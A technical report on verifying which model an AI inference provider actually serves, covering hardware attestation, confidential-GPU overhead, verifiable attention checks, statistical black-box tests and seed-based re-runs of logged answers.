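1. The developer gives the weight file to an audit program in a confidential virtual machine with a protected GPU. The audit program is public, so anyone can calculate its measurement.
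2. The program hashes the weights and runs a test, such as a benchmark of the model's resistance to prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material that a model reads).
3. The processor signs a report containing a hash of the weight digest, the test's configuration and the scores. The developer publishes these values with the report.
4. Later, the serving machine hashes the weights that it loads and includes the digest in its own report.
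5. The customer checks both reports. If the two digests are equal, the scores belong to the model that is answering her.

The audit report doesn't need a nonce, because it records a finished calculation whose result doesn't go out of date. The report can become invalid if the chip maker finds a flaw and revokes the firmware that the audit ran on. The developer then has to repeat the audit on updated hardware.

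The same approach can cover server code that a provider refuses to publish. An attested build program compiles the secret source code and certifies the resulting binary, while an attested audit program checks the same source code for faults. The customer checks that both certificates contain the same source digest and that the running server has the certified measurement. She also needs to be able to inspect the build and audit programs, because otherwise she is trusting their developers instead of the server's.

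Imamura acknowledges that a developer could run many audits and publish only the favourable ones. Customers or regulators can reduce this problem by naming in advance the tests they require. They also need to check which copy of the weights the developer audited. Scores for Arbor's final checkpoint (digest 7c1e) don't automatically apply to the 8-bit served copy (digest 52fa), because rounding the weights may have changed the model's behaviour.

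The language-model case is only a design so far. Imamura's prototype runs on SGX, an older Intel technology, where it checks the syntax of a Python script, scans it for common security faults and produces a signed report. The prototype shows that off-the-shelf tools can generate these certificates, but not how long an audit of a large model would take.

### How much speed a provider loses

Published measurements of the slowdown from confidential mode range from almost nothing to more than a third. Cai and colleagues tested an 8-billion-weight Llama model on one H100, a GPU from the Hopper generation. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested one H100 as it switched between three models of 7 or 8 billion weights. Two studies cover the newer Blackwell generation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*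 (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested B200s, and *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) tested B300s and a workstation-class card. The table gives the share of throughput each set-up lost in confidential mode.

| Hardware | Workload | Throughput lost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 8-billion-weight model, 64 requests at once | 3% | Cai and colleagues |
| One H100 | Same model, one request at a time | 15% | Cai and colleagues |
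| One H100 | Switching between three small models | 31 to 41% | Martínez Ibarra and colleagues |
| One B200 | 8-billion-weight model, standard software | 34 to 39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200 | 72-billion-weight model, modified software | Under 1% in most tests | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four B200s | 229-billion-weight model, 2,048-token replies | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | Same model, 2,048-token replies | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
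| Eight B200s | Same model, 256-token replies | 14% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300 | Models of 26 to 35 billion weights, standard settings | 13 to 28% | Yin and Wang |

Confidential computing barely slows calculation inside the GPU. On a B300, Yin and Wang measured a large matrix product at 99.8% of its normal speed. The delays come from traffic between the confidential virtual machine and the GPU, which the hardware has to encrypt and pass through a shared area of memory. Sustained transfers to the GPU fell from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second.

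Small messages also add delay. Asad and Grunseid found that each task the processor submits to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. Standard serving software submitted about 185 tasks for each step of text generation, which added roughly 2.3 milliseconds and lengthened the step from 4.5 milliseconds to 6.8. The extra time stays the same when the server handles more requests per step, so busy servers lose a smaller share of their throughput. Software that groups many tasks into one submission avoids most of the delay.

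This also explains why the two Blackwell studies seem to disagree. Serving software often tries to copy data while the GPU is calculating, but in confidential mode the copies block the program instead of running in the background. When Yin and Wang turned this feature off in confidential mode for a 27-billion-weight model, throughput rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. The ordinary server reached 4,522 with the feature on and 4,153 with it off, so with the feature off on both servers, confidential mode reduced throughput by only about 1%. Asad and Grunseid kept the feature on and moved the blocking copies to a separate thread, which removed most of the loss on a single GPU.

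With several GPUs, software can't remove all of the slowdown, because the GPUs also encrypt the data they send each other. Asad and Grunseid found that this cut the bandwidth of the links between them by 10 to 18%. Processing a prompt generates a lot of this traffic in one burst, and a long reply spreads the delay over more tokens, which is why the loss on eight GPUs fell so sharply between 256-token and 2,048-token replies. Running each copy of the model on four B200s instead of eight halved the loss from encryption and kept 94% of the throughput.

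The loss also depends on how the provider divides the model between GPUs. When Asad and Grunseid split each attention calculation between GPUs, the loss grew from 9% with 4,000-token prompts to 14.5% with 32,000-token prompts. With another model, whose attention calculations each stayed on a single GPU, the loss shrank from 11% to 2%.

Loading a model is slow because all the weights have to cross the encrypted path, which is what slowed the server that kept switching between three models. Yin and Wang took 287 seconds to load a model with 120 billion weights using standard software, and 8.4 seconds using a loader they designed for confidential mode. A provider that starts new servers whenever demand rises needs the faster loader, but one that keeps a single model on each machine will rarely notice the difference.

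The figures for Blackwell come from employees of two companies, Confidential.ai and Phala. Yin and Wang ran most of their headline tests only once, so their results are better evidence for large effects than for differences of a few per cent. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the time needed to start a confidential machine or verify its reports. These delays occur mainly with new servers and new connections, so they should matter little in a long session and more to a customer who opens a new connection for each short request.

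### Trusting the processor but not the GPU

*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriAttn, a design that needs no protected GPU. A confidential virtual machine on the CPU sends calculations to an ordinary, untrusted GPU and checks the results before using them.

The checks have to take much less work than the calculations they verify. In attention, one step that takes a lot of computation is the matrix product U = EV, where E contains a weight for each pair of tokens and V contains a row of numbers for each token. The processor picks a secret random vector w and compares E(Vw) with Uw. It computes Vw first, so it only ever multiplies a matrix by a vector. For a 6,000-token prompt with 128 numbers per token, this takes about 38 million multiplications for each part of the attention calculation, compared with 4.6 billion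 for the full product.

Softmax also requires the exponential of every score, and VeriAttn checks a whole row of exponentials with one logarithm. If the scores are s_1, s_2, … and the GPU returns y_1, y_2, …, the processor picks secret whole numbers a_1, a_2, … and tests whether

log(y_1^a_1 · y_2^a_2 · …) = a_1·s_1 + a_2·s_2 + …

Suppose the scores are 1 and 2, and the secret numbers are 3 and 5. The right side is 13. The correct exponentials, 2.718 and 7.389, also give 13 on the left. If the GPU returns 7 instead of 7.389, the left side is 12.73.

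Both tests need a tolerance because floating-point results are never exact, and the developers set it by measuring honest runs. For the matrix product, the chance of missing an error depends on the error's size. If the largest error in a row is ten times the tolerance, one check misses it at most 8% of the time, and five independent checks all miss it about three times in a million. If the largest error only equals the tolerance, five checks can all miss it about 15% of the time, and this chance rises towards 100% for smaller errors. VeriAttn therefore catches large changes reliably, but a provider could still make small ones within the tolerance.

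Chen and colleagues tested VeriAttn on four models with 3 to 14 billion weights, using an Intel TDX machine with an NVIDIA H20 GPU. With 6,000-token prompts, VeriAttn produced the first token 3.1 to 5.2 times faster than the protected processor running the whole model alone. It was 2.6 to 3.4 times faster than an older scheme that sends matrix products to the GPU but calculates softmax on the processor. For 10,000-token replies, it was 2.2 to 3.2 times faster than the processor alone.

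These comparisons don't include an ordinary GPU server, so they can't show what a provider would lose by adopting VeriAttn. The prompt tests handled one request at a time, whereas commercial servers handle many at once. The design doesn't hide the weights or the customer's text from the GPU's software. It would suit a provider whose GPUs lack a confidential mode, or a customer who trusts Intel or AMD but not NVIDIA. The measured program on the processor would still have to hash the weights and report the digest, as in the standard procedure.

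### What the customer has to trust

Every hardware report depends on the chip maker's signing keys. Anyone who obtained them could create valid reports for machines that don't exist. The customer also relies on the firmware that takes the measurements. When chip makers find a flaw in it, they issue an update and revoke the old version, so the customer's software needs a current revocation list. Without one, it may accept a report from a machine with a known flaw.

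The server code has to be correct as well as public, because an attacker who exploits a bug in it can change the program's behaviour without changing the measurement, which identifies the program that started. The build tools also have to be trustworthy, since a malicious compiler could insert a back door that doesn't appear in the source code. Information can also leak from protected memory through side channels such as timing. Chen and colleagues note that such leaks mainly threaten secrecy but can undermine integrity if they reveal a key used for authentication. For example, a cheaper machine could impersonate the server if it had the server's connection key.

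Published physical attacks let someone with access to the hardware forge attestation reports, so attestation is much weaker evidence when the provider is itself the suspect. Imamura recommends that a party with no reason to cheat host the attested build and audit programs, and suggests cloud companies. This reasoning also applies to serving. If Arbor rents its machines from an independent cloud company, its own staff can't easily get physical access to them. If Arbor owns the data centre, the customer needs some other reason to believe that nobody has tampered with the hardware, such as inspections or evidence from the endpoint's replies.

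Attestation has a further gap when a model runs on several GPUs. According to Yin and Wang, a program called Fabric Manager runs on the host of a B300 machine and divides its GPUs among customers. A customer's confidential machine can verify each GPU and see whether the links between them are working, but it can't yet verify Fabric Manager, its configuration, or the routing tables in the switches that connect the GPUs. Arbor's 34-gigabyte model doesn't depend on these components because it fits on one GPU, but the largest commercial models need several.

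Finally, attestation requires the provider to buy suitable hardware, publish or certify its server code, and let customers request reports. Customers can't do any of this themselves, so a provider that wants to hide a substitution can decline to offer attestation. An honest provider might also decline because the changes take time and money, so a refusal isn't evidence of cheating. Without attestation, customers can only test the endpoint's answers, though a regulator or a large customer may be able to demand more.

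### What a service's report should contain

A service can offer genuine hardware attestation without showing which model it runs. Many customers want confidential computing because it keeps their prompts secret from the machine's operator, and an attestation report can support that secrecy claim even if it contains nothing about the weights.

The information page for Cai and colleagues' example endpoint lists the launch measurement, a hash of the connection key, and links to the firmware, kernel and startup files, so that a customer can recalculate the measurement. The kernel's command line contains a hash of the system disk. The page also names the model, Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but the displayed fields don't include a digest of its weights. To link the name to a particular weights file, the customer would have to study the server program on the disk and find out how it checks the weights.

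Before relying on an attested service, a customer should get answers to these questions:

- Does the signed report contain a weight digest, or does the digest appear only on a web page?
- Does that digest belong to the served copy, after any rounding, and does it match the binding record?
- Does the report include the connection key, and does her software compare it with the key in use?
- Does it include the GPU's report as well as the processor's?
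- Does the attested endpoint handle all requests under the model's name, or only those from customers who ask for confidential service?

If Arbor offers arbor-large-3 at both an ordinary address and an attested one, a perfect report from the attested address is no evidence about the ordinary one, even though both use the same model name.

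## Testing an endpoint from its answers alone

Even if a provider refuses to supply proofs or hardware reports, its answers to customers carry information about the model that produced them. A verifier who has a trusted copy of the model can send the same prompts to the endpoint and to the copy, then test whether both sets of answers could have come from one model. Arbor's model is closed, so only an auditor who holds the weights can do this. The auditor should compare the endpoint with the 8-bit served copy, because the final checkpoint's answers would differ slightly from the endpoint's even if Arbor had done nothing wrong.

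### False alarms and missed substitutions

Because of random sampling, two sets of answers from the same model rarely match word for word. The verifier therefore uses a statistical test, which starts from the null hypothesis that the endpoint and the trusted copy give every possible answer with the same probability. The verifier measures how much the two sets of answers differ, then calculates the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value falls below a level chosen in advance, often 5%, the verifier rejects the null hypothesis.

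A test's false-alarm rate is the probability that it rejects an honest endpoint, and its power is the probability that it rejects one serving something other than the claimed model. Power depends on how much the substitute differs from the claimed model, what share of the traffic it handles and how many answers the verifier collects. A test with 30% power against a substitute misses it 70% of the time, so a pass is weak evidence of honest service.

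### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the sets by counting matching tokens:

1. The verifier chooses about 25 prompts and collects an average of ten answers to each from both the endpoint and the trusted copy.
2. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, the verifier counts the positions where both have the same token.
3. The verifier averages these counts within the trusted set, within the endpoint's set and between the two sets. The distance is the first average plus the second, minus twice the third.
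4. The verifier mixes all the answers, splits them at random many times and recalculates the distance. The p-value is the share of random splits with a distance at least as large as the real one.

Suppose the trusted copy answers one prompt with "the old grey cat" and "the old grey dog", and the endpoint answers with "the small black cat" and "the small black dog". Within each set, the two answers match in three positions. Between the sets, they match in 1.5 positions on average. The distance is therefore 3 + 3 − 2·1.5 = 3, whereas the average distance between two sets from the same model would be about 0. Four answers can be split into two pairs in only three ways, with distances of 3, 0 and −3. The real split has the largest distance of the three, so the p-value is 1/3. The verifier can't reject anything at that p-value, which is why the test needs hundreds of answers.

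With 250 answers from each side, the test had a median power of 77.4% against lower-precision copies and copies with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). It had much less power to distinguish 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model, and the test detected the change more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

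When the endpoint served a completely different model, power was 100% for most pairs of the 13 models tested. The exceptions were pairs within the Llama family. Power to distinguish the 8-billion-weight Llama-3.1 from the 70-billion-weight version was only 75%, although a provider could save a lot of money by serving the smaller model instead of the larger one.

Gao and colleagues used this test to audit 31 Llama endpoints that nine companies ran in the summer of 2024, and flagged 11. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. At their 1% significance level, 31 honest endpoints should produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so chance can't explain the result. But the test doesn't identify the cause of a difference. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's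 weights as GPT-3.5-Turbo is, but its answers looked less varied than the reference answers, which altered sampling settings could explain.

### Ranking one answer per prompt

Ten answers to the same prompt make a pattern that a provider could recognise. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, need only one:

1. The verifier takes a prompt from real conversations and gets one answer from the endpoint.
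2. The trusted copy generates 100 answers to the same prompt.
3. The verifier scores every answer with the trusted copy. At each position, the copy orders its vocabulary from most to least probable, and the verifier takes the logarithm of the chosen token's place in that order. The score is the average over the answer, so an answer made entirely of first choices scores 0.
4. The verifier calculates the share of trusted answers that score lower than the endpoint's answer, with a random number to settle ties. This share is the endpoint's rank for that prompt.
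5. After 100 prompts, the verifier tests whether the ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the endpoint runs the claimed model, its answer is another draw from the same distribution as the trusted answers, so its rank among them is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. A different model tends to choose tokens that the trusted copy considers less likely, which pushes the ranks towards 1. A lower sampling temperature makes a model choose its most likely tokens more often, which pushes the ranks towards 0.

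To measure unevenness, the verifier sorts the n ranks and calculates the Cramér–von Mises statistic, where r_(i) is the i-th smallest rank:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ_i [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r_(i)]²

Here is an example with four prompts and 20 trusted answers per prompt. Perfectly even ranks would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875.

| Endpoint | Trusted answers that score lower | Sorted ranks | ω² |
|---|---|---|---|
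| Honest | 15, 3, 8, 18 | 0.15, 0.40, 0.75, 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Substitute | 18, 16, 20, 19 | 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 1.00 | 0.87 |

An honest endpoint exceeds roughly 0.45 only one time in 20, so the verifier rejects the second endpoint and not the first.

Zhu and colleagues compared their test with the two-sample test of Gao and colleagues, allowing each test 100 requests to the endpoint. They varied the share of answers coming from a lower-precision copy, from 0 to 100%, and averaged each test's power over that range.

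| Claimed model | 4-bit copy: rank test | 4-bit copy: two-sample test | 8-bit copy: rank test | 8-bit copy: two-sample test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 39% | 21% | 5% | 4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% | 63% | 13% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 59% | 50% | 5% | 9% |

Both tests have a false-alarm rate of about 5%, so an average power of 5% is no better than chance. Neither test can reliably detect an 8-bit copy with 100 requests. The rank test was much better at detecting instructions that a provider had secretly added to disable a model's safety training, with average power of 86 to 90%. It also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data.

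On live services, the two tests mostly agreed. Both rejected Llama-3.2-3B at the hosts Nebius and Novita in at least 94% of trials. But the two-sample test also rejected Mistral-7B at Hugging Face every time, which Zhu and colleagues traced to a missing space at the start of each answer. After they restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%, close to the rank test's 19%. The rank test's main drawback is the local computation it needs, since 100 prompts require 10,000 answers from the trusted copy.

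### Substitutions that text-based checks miss

Cai and colleagues tried several methods against a provider that wants to avoid detection. All the methods in the table use only the text of the answers.

| Method | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise a model's style | It was right 49 to 52% of the time on 8-bit copies of four models, where guessing gives 50% |
| Ask the model who it is | The answers gave a family name at best, and a hidden instruction could change it |
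| Two-sample test | Power fell to about the false-alarm rate when an 8-bit copy wrote 20% of the answers |
| Compare benchmark scores | An 8-bit copy of Llama-3-70B scored 77.8% on MMLU, against 78.2% for the original |
| Turn off random sampling and look for identical answers | No host's answers to 100 prompts all matched the local copy's |

Style can still help tell some models apart. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same type of classifier was about 98% accurate at distinguishing different models, and about 80% accurate at distinguishing larger and smaller models in the same series. The classifier fails when the substitute is a rounded version of the same weights. Questions about identity have a similar limit, because models answered correctly less than 5% of the time when asked directly about their size or precision.

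Benchmarks can detect a large drop in ability, but a provider that doesn't disclose its sampling temperature can blame a low score on the temperature. The last method can also produce false alarms, because honest servers round their calculations differently. Repeating exact requests with a known random seed can be more informative, but the provider has to disclose more.

The two-sample results seem to conflict. Gao and colleagues found that the test had high power against 8-bit copies, while Cai and colleagues measured a power below 20% on smaller models, even when the 8-bit copy wrote every answer. Both used 25 Wikipedia prompts and answers of up to 50 tokens. The low 8-bit figures from Zhu and colleagues suggest that power varies widely from model to model, so a verifier can infer little about any particular model from a median of 77.4%. A verifier with the weights can measure the test's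 power for that model by rounding them to 8 bits, running the test repeatedly against that copy and counting how often it detects the change.

### Comparing returned token probabilities

Some endpoints return token probabilities along with the text. A verifier can feed the same text into the trusted copy and compare the probabilities. This reveals far more than the text alone, because the model calculates the probabilities directly and then uses them to draw each token at random. Even rounding the weights shifts the probabilities. Cai and colleagues consider this comparison the strongest of the software methods they tried.

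The numbers still don't match exactly when different machines serve the correct checkpoint. Cai and colleagues saw differences between H100 and A100 processors, between serving programs, and between versions of the same program. The verifier therefore needs a tolerance based on runs of the correct checkpoint, and the most similar substitute models can fall within it.

The method also depends on how many candidate tokens the endpoint returns for each position. In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned up to 20, Google's Vertex AI returned five, Together.ai returned one, and Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon Bedrock returned none. A provider can stop returning these tokens at any time, and several large providers restricted a related feature after researchers used it to reconstruct models' full probability distributions.

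Even 20 candidates may be too few, because the most revealing tokens are often those to which the claimed model assigns very low probability, and these fall outside the list. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that limiting the calculation to the top 20 tokens reduced power from 69% to 8% in one test on answers of up to 400 tokens. They instead used the trusted copy's full probabilities, which requires the weights but no extra information from the endpoint.

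### Allowing for honest differences between hosts

Hosts choose their own sampling temperature, repetition penalties and hidden instructions, often without documenting them. Each setting affects the answers, so a strict comparison with one reference set-up can reject a host that runs the right weights. A test loose enough to allow for all these settings may no longer detect anything. Mei and colleagues at TokenRhythm Technologies try to separate the effects of honest settings from those of replacing the model. An honest setting shifts all the answers together, whereas a provider that replaces the model on some requests creates a few answers that stand out.

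1. The verifier scores each answer by how surprising it is. If the trusted copy would expect a total surprise of 100, with a standard deviation of 10, and the answer's total is 130, the score is 3.
2. The verifier adjusts the trusted copy's temperature until the scores of the whole batch are centred on zero. This removes most of the effect of the host's settings.
3. The verifier counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares the count with a threshold. To set the threshold, the verifier runs the trusted copy under 16 to 19 plausible set-ups and picks a count that no honest set-up exceeds more than 5% of the time.

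The test had a false alarm rate of at most 6.9% on 26 endpoints that the team classified as ordinary honest hosts. The table gives its power when the claimed model was Qwen3.8-27B and a substitute model wrote 10% of 200 answers.

| Substitute | Answers of up to 30 tokens | Answers of up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A DeepSeek model | 100% | 100% |
| A smaller Qwen3.8 model | 83% | 99% |
| The previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
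| The previous release from its developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

The last two rows show the same model on two services, so the substitute's settings can matter as much as its weights. For the short answers, the threshold was seven, so the test raises an alarm only if at least eight answers stand out. A 10% substitution puts about 20 answers from the substitute in the batch.

When Mei and colleagues set the older tests' thresholds to allow for the same range of honest settings, the two-sample test and the rank test had zero power against 10% substitution on short answers. The team adapted these competing methods itself, and other researchers haven't yet confirmed the result. Still, it shows how much the earlier power figures depend on knowing the host's settings.

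The allowance for honest variation also makes the test less useful for checking precision. The plausible set-ups include 8-bit and 4-bit copies, so the test is designed to pass both. If Arbor declared 8-bit weights but served 4-bit ones, an auditor would need another method to detect it. Yet in 79 to 99% of trials, the test flagged a host that adds its own instructions, even though the host documents them.

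### Developers' checks of outside hosts

Developers of open-weight models also have a reason to test hosts, because users may blame the model for a host's mistakes. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes six checks that the company released with its Kimi K2.6 model. Users had reported strange benchmark scores, and Moonshot found that wrong sampling settings caused many of them and that differences between hosts were widespread.

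The checks confirm that a host enforces the right settings, then test image handling, long mathematical answers, calls to outside tools, and programming. The long answers are meant to expose memory bugs and damage from rounding that short tests miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. Moonshot AI plans to publish the results on a leaderboard, which would put pressure on careless hosts.

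The tool-calling check described in EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* replays an official set of prompts and tests whether the host's model calls tools in the same situations as the developer's own service, and with equivalent contents. A failure doesn't show that the host swapped the model, because faulty serving software can also cause one. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a first attempt to run the genuine, published Kimi K2 weights on standard vLLM software, which gave broken results on this check because of faults in the software. Moonshot's main endpoint had made 1,286 tool calls on the same check without a formatting error.

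### Closed models and earlier answers

A customer of a closed model has no trusted copy to compare against. If she buys through a reseller, she can use the developer's official endpoint as the reference. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this for three resellers that don't document where they get their models. They sent chosen questions to 24 endpoints and compared the answers with a database of known models. Eleven resembled a different model from the one advertised. At two resellers, the model sold as "GPT-5" most resembled a version of GLM-4 with only 9 billion weights.

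Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on endpoints they had set up themselves. It wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions, while the two-sample test missed about 19%. The trial included only three kinds of substitution, so the error rates could be higher for others. A match doesn't guarantee normal performance. All three resellers' versions of Gemini-2.5-flash matched the right model, yet scored about 37% on a medical exam where the official endpoint scored 84%.

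*KBF* (2026), which builds its fingerprints from the limits of what a model knows, also uses an official endpoint as its reference. It detected all 155 substitutions in its tests and raised no alarms in 16 honest comparisons. Sixteen comparisons are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a method that wrongly flagged 17% of honest endpoints would still raise no alarms about one time in 20. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) extends the goal of this kind of comparison from detecting substitution to estimating how much traffic the provider diverts and which model receives it.

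All these methods assume that the official endpoint is honest. To test the developer itself, an outsider can only compare the endpoint with its own past. Gao and colleagues point out that their two-sample test works for this if the endpoint's earlier answers replace the trusted copy's. Such a drift test can reveal a silent update, but like a repeated hash, it can't show that the model was the right one to begin with. If Arbor changed only its hidden instructions, the test could raise an alarm although the weights were still correct. The verifier should keep a fixed set of early answers as the baseline, because a provider that diverts slightly more traffic each week might pass every comparison with the week before.

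### Providers that recognise a test

A provider can defeat any of these tests if it recognises the verifier's requests and sends them to the genuine model. Public test sets, including the fixed prompts that developers use to check hosts, are especially vulnerable because the provider can compare incoming prompts with them. A provider could also look for repeated prompts or for known auditors' accounts.

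Test requests should therefore resemble ordinary traffic. The verifier can use prompts from real conversations, send each one once, spread them over time and pay through ordinary accounts. Even then, a provider that knows the method may evade it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such a provider could predict which prompts would give revealing answers and send only those to the genuine model. They haven't tested their method against a provider that does this.

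A customer of an open-weight model can check an endpoint without sending test requests. The method of Mei and colleagues needs only one answer per prompt, so she can set the threshold on similar prompts and then apply the method to answers she has already received in her normal work. The provider could not have recognised these requests as tests, but the result covers only her own traffic.

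## Re-running sampled answers on trusted weights

If Arbor cooperates, an auditor can pick answers that customers have already received and do a reference run of each one, instead of sending test requests that Arbor might recognise. With the random numbers that the server used for sampling, the auditor can predict almost every token of an honest answer, so this check needs much less text than comparing two sets of randomly sampled answers.

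### Commit to the log, then draw the sample

1. The auditor gets the served copy from Arbor, hashes the file and compares the result with 52fa, the digest in the binding record. The auditor also checks the settings against digest e833.
2. For every request, Arbor's server logs the full prompt with any hidden instructions, the answer, the sampling settings and the seed. The seed is the number from which the server generates its random draws.
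3. Every hour, Arbor hashes the new entries into a Merkle tree and publishes the root.
4. The auditor then picks entries at random.
5. Arbor reveals those entries, along with the hashes that connect each one to the root.
6. The auditor runs each prompt and answer through the trusted copy and scores how well the served tokens fit.

Without the first step, Arbor could give the auditor the cheap model it actually serves, and every repeat would match. If the auditor has only the final checkpoint (digest 7c1e), they must first apply the same 8-bit conversion as Arbor. Different settings can also cause mismatches. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) tested public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B and found that two diverged from the reference, probably in large part because they used an older format for turning a conversation into a single text.

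Arbor has to publish the log's root before the auditor selects entries. If the auditor named the entries first, Arbor could run the genuine model on those prompts alone and write the new answers into the log. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) applies the same rule within a single answer. The provider hashes the request, the answer and a summary of the model's internal values into a tree, and publishes the root before the verifier asks to see any position. This stops the provider from waiting to see which positions the verifier picks and then computing their values on a different model.

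Arbor must not control the selection either. Suppose 1% of the entries are substitutions and a hash of the root selects 299 entries. About 5% of selections would miss every substitution, so Arbor could keep changing a harmless detail in one entry and recalculating the root, and expect to find such a selection within about 20 attempts. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which applies sampling to proofs of inference, reports a measured attack of this kind and uses a beacon to counter it, meaning a public source of random numbers that nobody can predict or influence. A beacon also lets customers confirm that the auditor didn't choose convenient entries.

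In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider commits to each answer separately. The server records the model's token scores whenever it makes a choice and sends a commitment to them with the answer. The scores take up about 1 kilobyte per token, even for the largest open models. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer and reveals its identity only after the answers have arrived, when the provider can no longer change what it committed to.

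### Why an honest repeat can differ

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that GPU cores finishing in a random order is rarely why results differ between runs. A server that processes exactly the same set of requests twice will usually produce identical results. Rounding does depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and many engineers assume that this order is random because thousands of cores work at once and any of them may finish first.

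The same prompt can get different answers because the set of requests processed with it changes. Serving software splits up its sums differently depending on the batch size, which is the number of requests it handles together, and a customer can't know how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with random sampling turned off, and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that adds in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally takes 26.

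The results of a re-run also depend on the hardware and software versions. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran the same prompt on seven NVIDIA products. Two versions of the A100 produced bit-for-bit identical results, as did the H100 and H200, but the A100's results differed from the H100's. Moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of NVIDIA's CUDA software changed the model's internal values by 1 to 5%, while moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on an A100.

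Mixture-of-experts models can magnify a small difference. If two experts are nearly tied for a token, rounding can determine which one processes it, and their outputs may be quite different. Some servers also limit how many tokens each expert processes, so a token's route can depend on other customers' text.

Karvonen and colleagues measured how often re-running a model with the same seed produced the same token. Two dense models with 8 billion parameters matched about 99% of the time on every honest set-up. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, matched 99.9% of the time on the same GPU type and software, 97% when the server used an A100 and the auditor an H200, and 95% when the server used different software. The experiments don't show whether the mixture-of-experts design or the serving software caused the larger differences.

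### Token-DiFR

Token-DiFR, short for token divergence from reference, uses the seed to remove almost all the randomness from the comparison. Most serving software draws a token by adding a random number to every token's score and taking the highest total:

z_i = ℓ_i + T·g_i

Here ℓ_i is the model's score for token i, T is the sampling temperature, and g_i is a random number generated from the seed. The g_i follow a Gumbel distribution, so the probability of choosing each token is exactly its softmax probability. Anyone who knows the seed can generate the same numbers.

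The auditor runs the prompt and the served answer through the trusted copy in a single pass, which often processes tokens three to five times as fast as generating them. At each position, the auditor finds the token t̂ with the highest total and compares it with the served token t*:

δ = z_t̂ − z_t*

Suppose the temperature is 1 and the vocabulary has only three words.

| Token | Score | Random number | Total |
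|---|---|---|---|
| large | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| big | 1.9 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| huge | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The auditor expects "big". If the server wrote "big", δ is 0. If it wrote "large", δ is 0.1, which a small rounding difference could explain. If it wrote "huge", δ is 0.9, which is much harder to explain. Without the seed, "huge" would be unremarkable, because the model chooses it about 10% of the time.

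The auditor caps δ so that a single odd token can't dominate the result, then averages it over many tokens. A token that the sampling settings should have excluded gets the maximum value.

Arbor shouldn't be free to choose the seed, because for a short answer it could try many seeds until one made a cheaper model's tokens look correct. The customer can supply the seed, or Arbor can derive it from the customer's nonce.

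Karvonen and colleagues tested three models on 2,000 prompts, with answers of up to 512 tokens. They compared honest servers with servers that each had one fault, such as weights rounded to 4 bits. They report the AUC, the probability that a random batch of tokens from the faulty server scores worse than a random honest batch. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table shows results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the most difficult of the three models. The "strict" columns count only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1%. The "8-bit cache" server rounded its stored attention values for earlier tokens.

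| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights, strict | 8-bit cache | 8-bit cache, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.537 |
| 300 | 0.9993 | 0.977 | 0.922 | 0.587 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.718 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.930 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The headline result, an AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, is from the second column. An auditor who wants few false alarms should rely on the strict column and collect closer to 1,000 tokens. The test needs this many because the 4-bit model chose the same token as the reference 93% of the time, and matching tokens don't help distinguish the two models.

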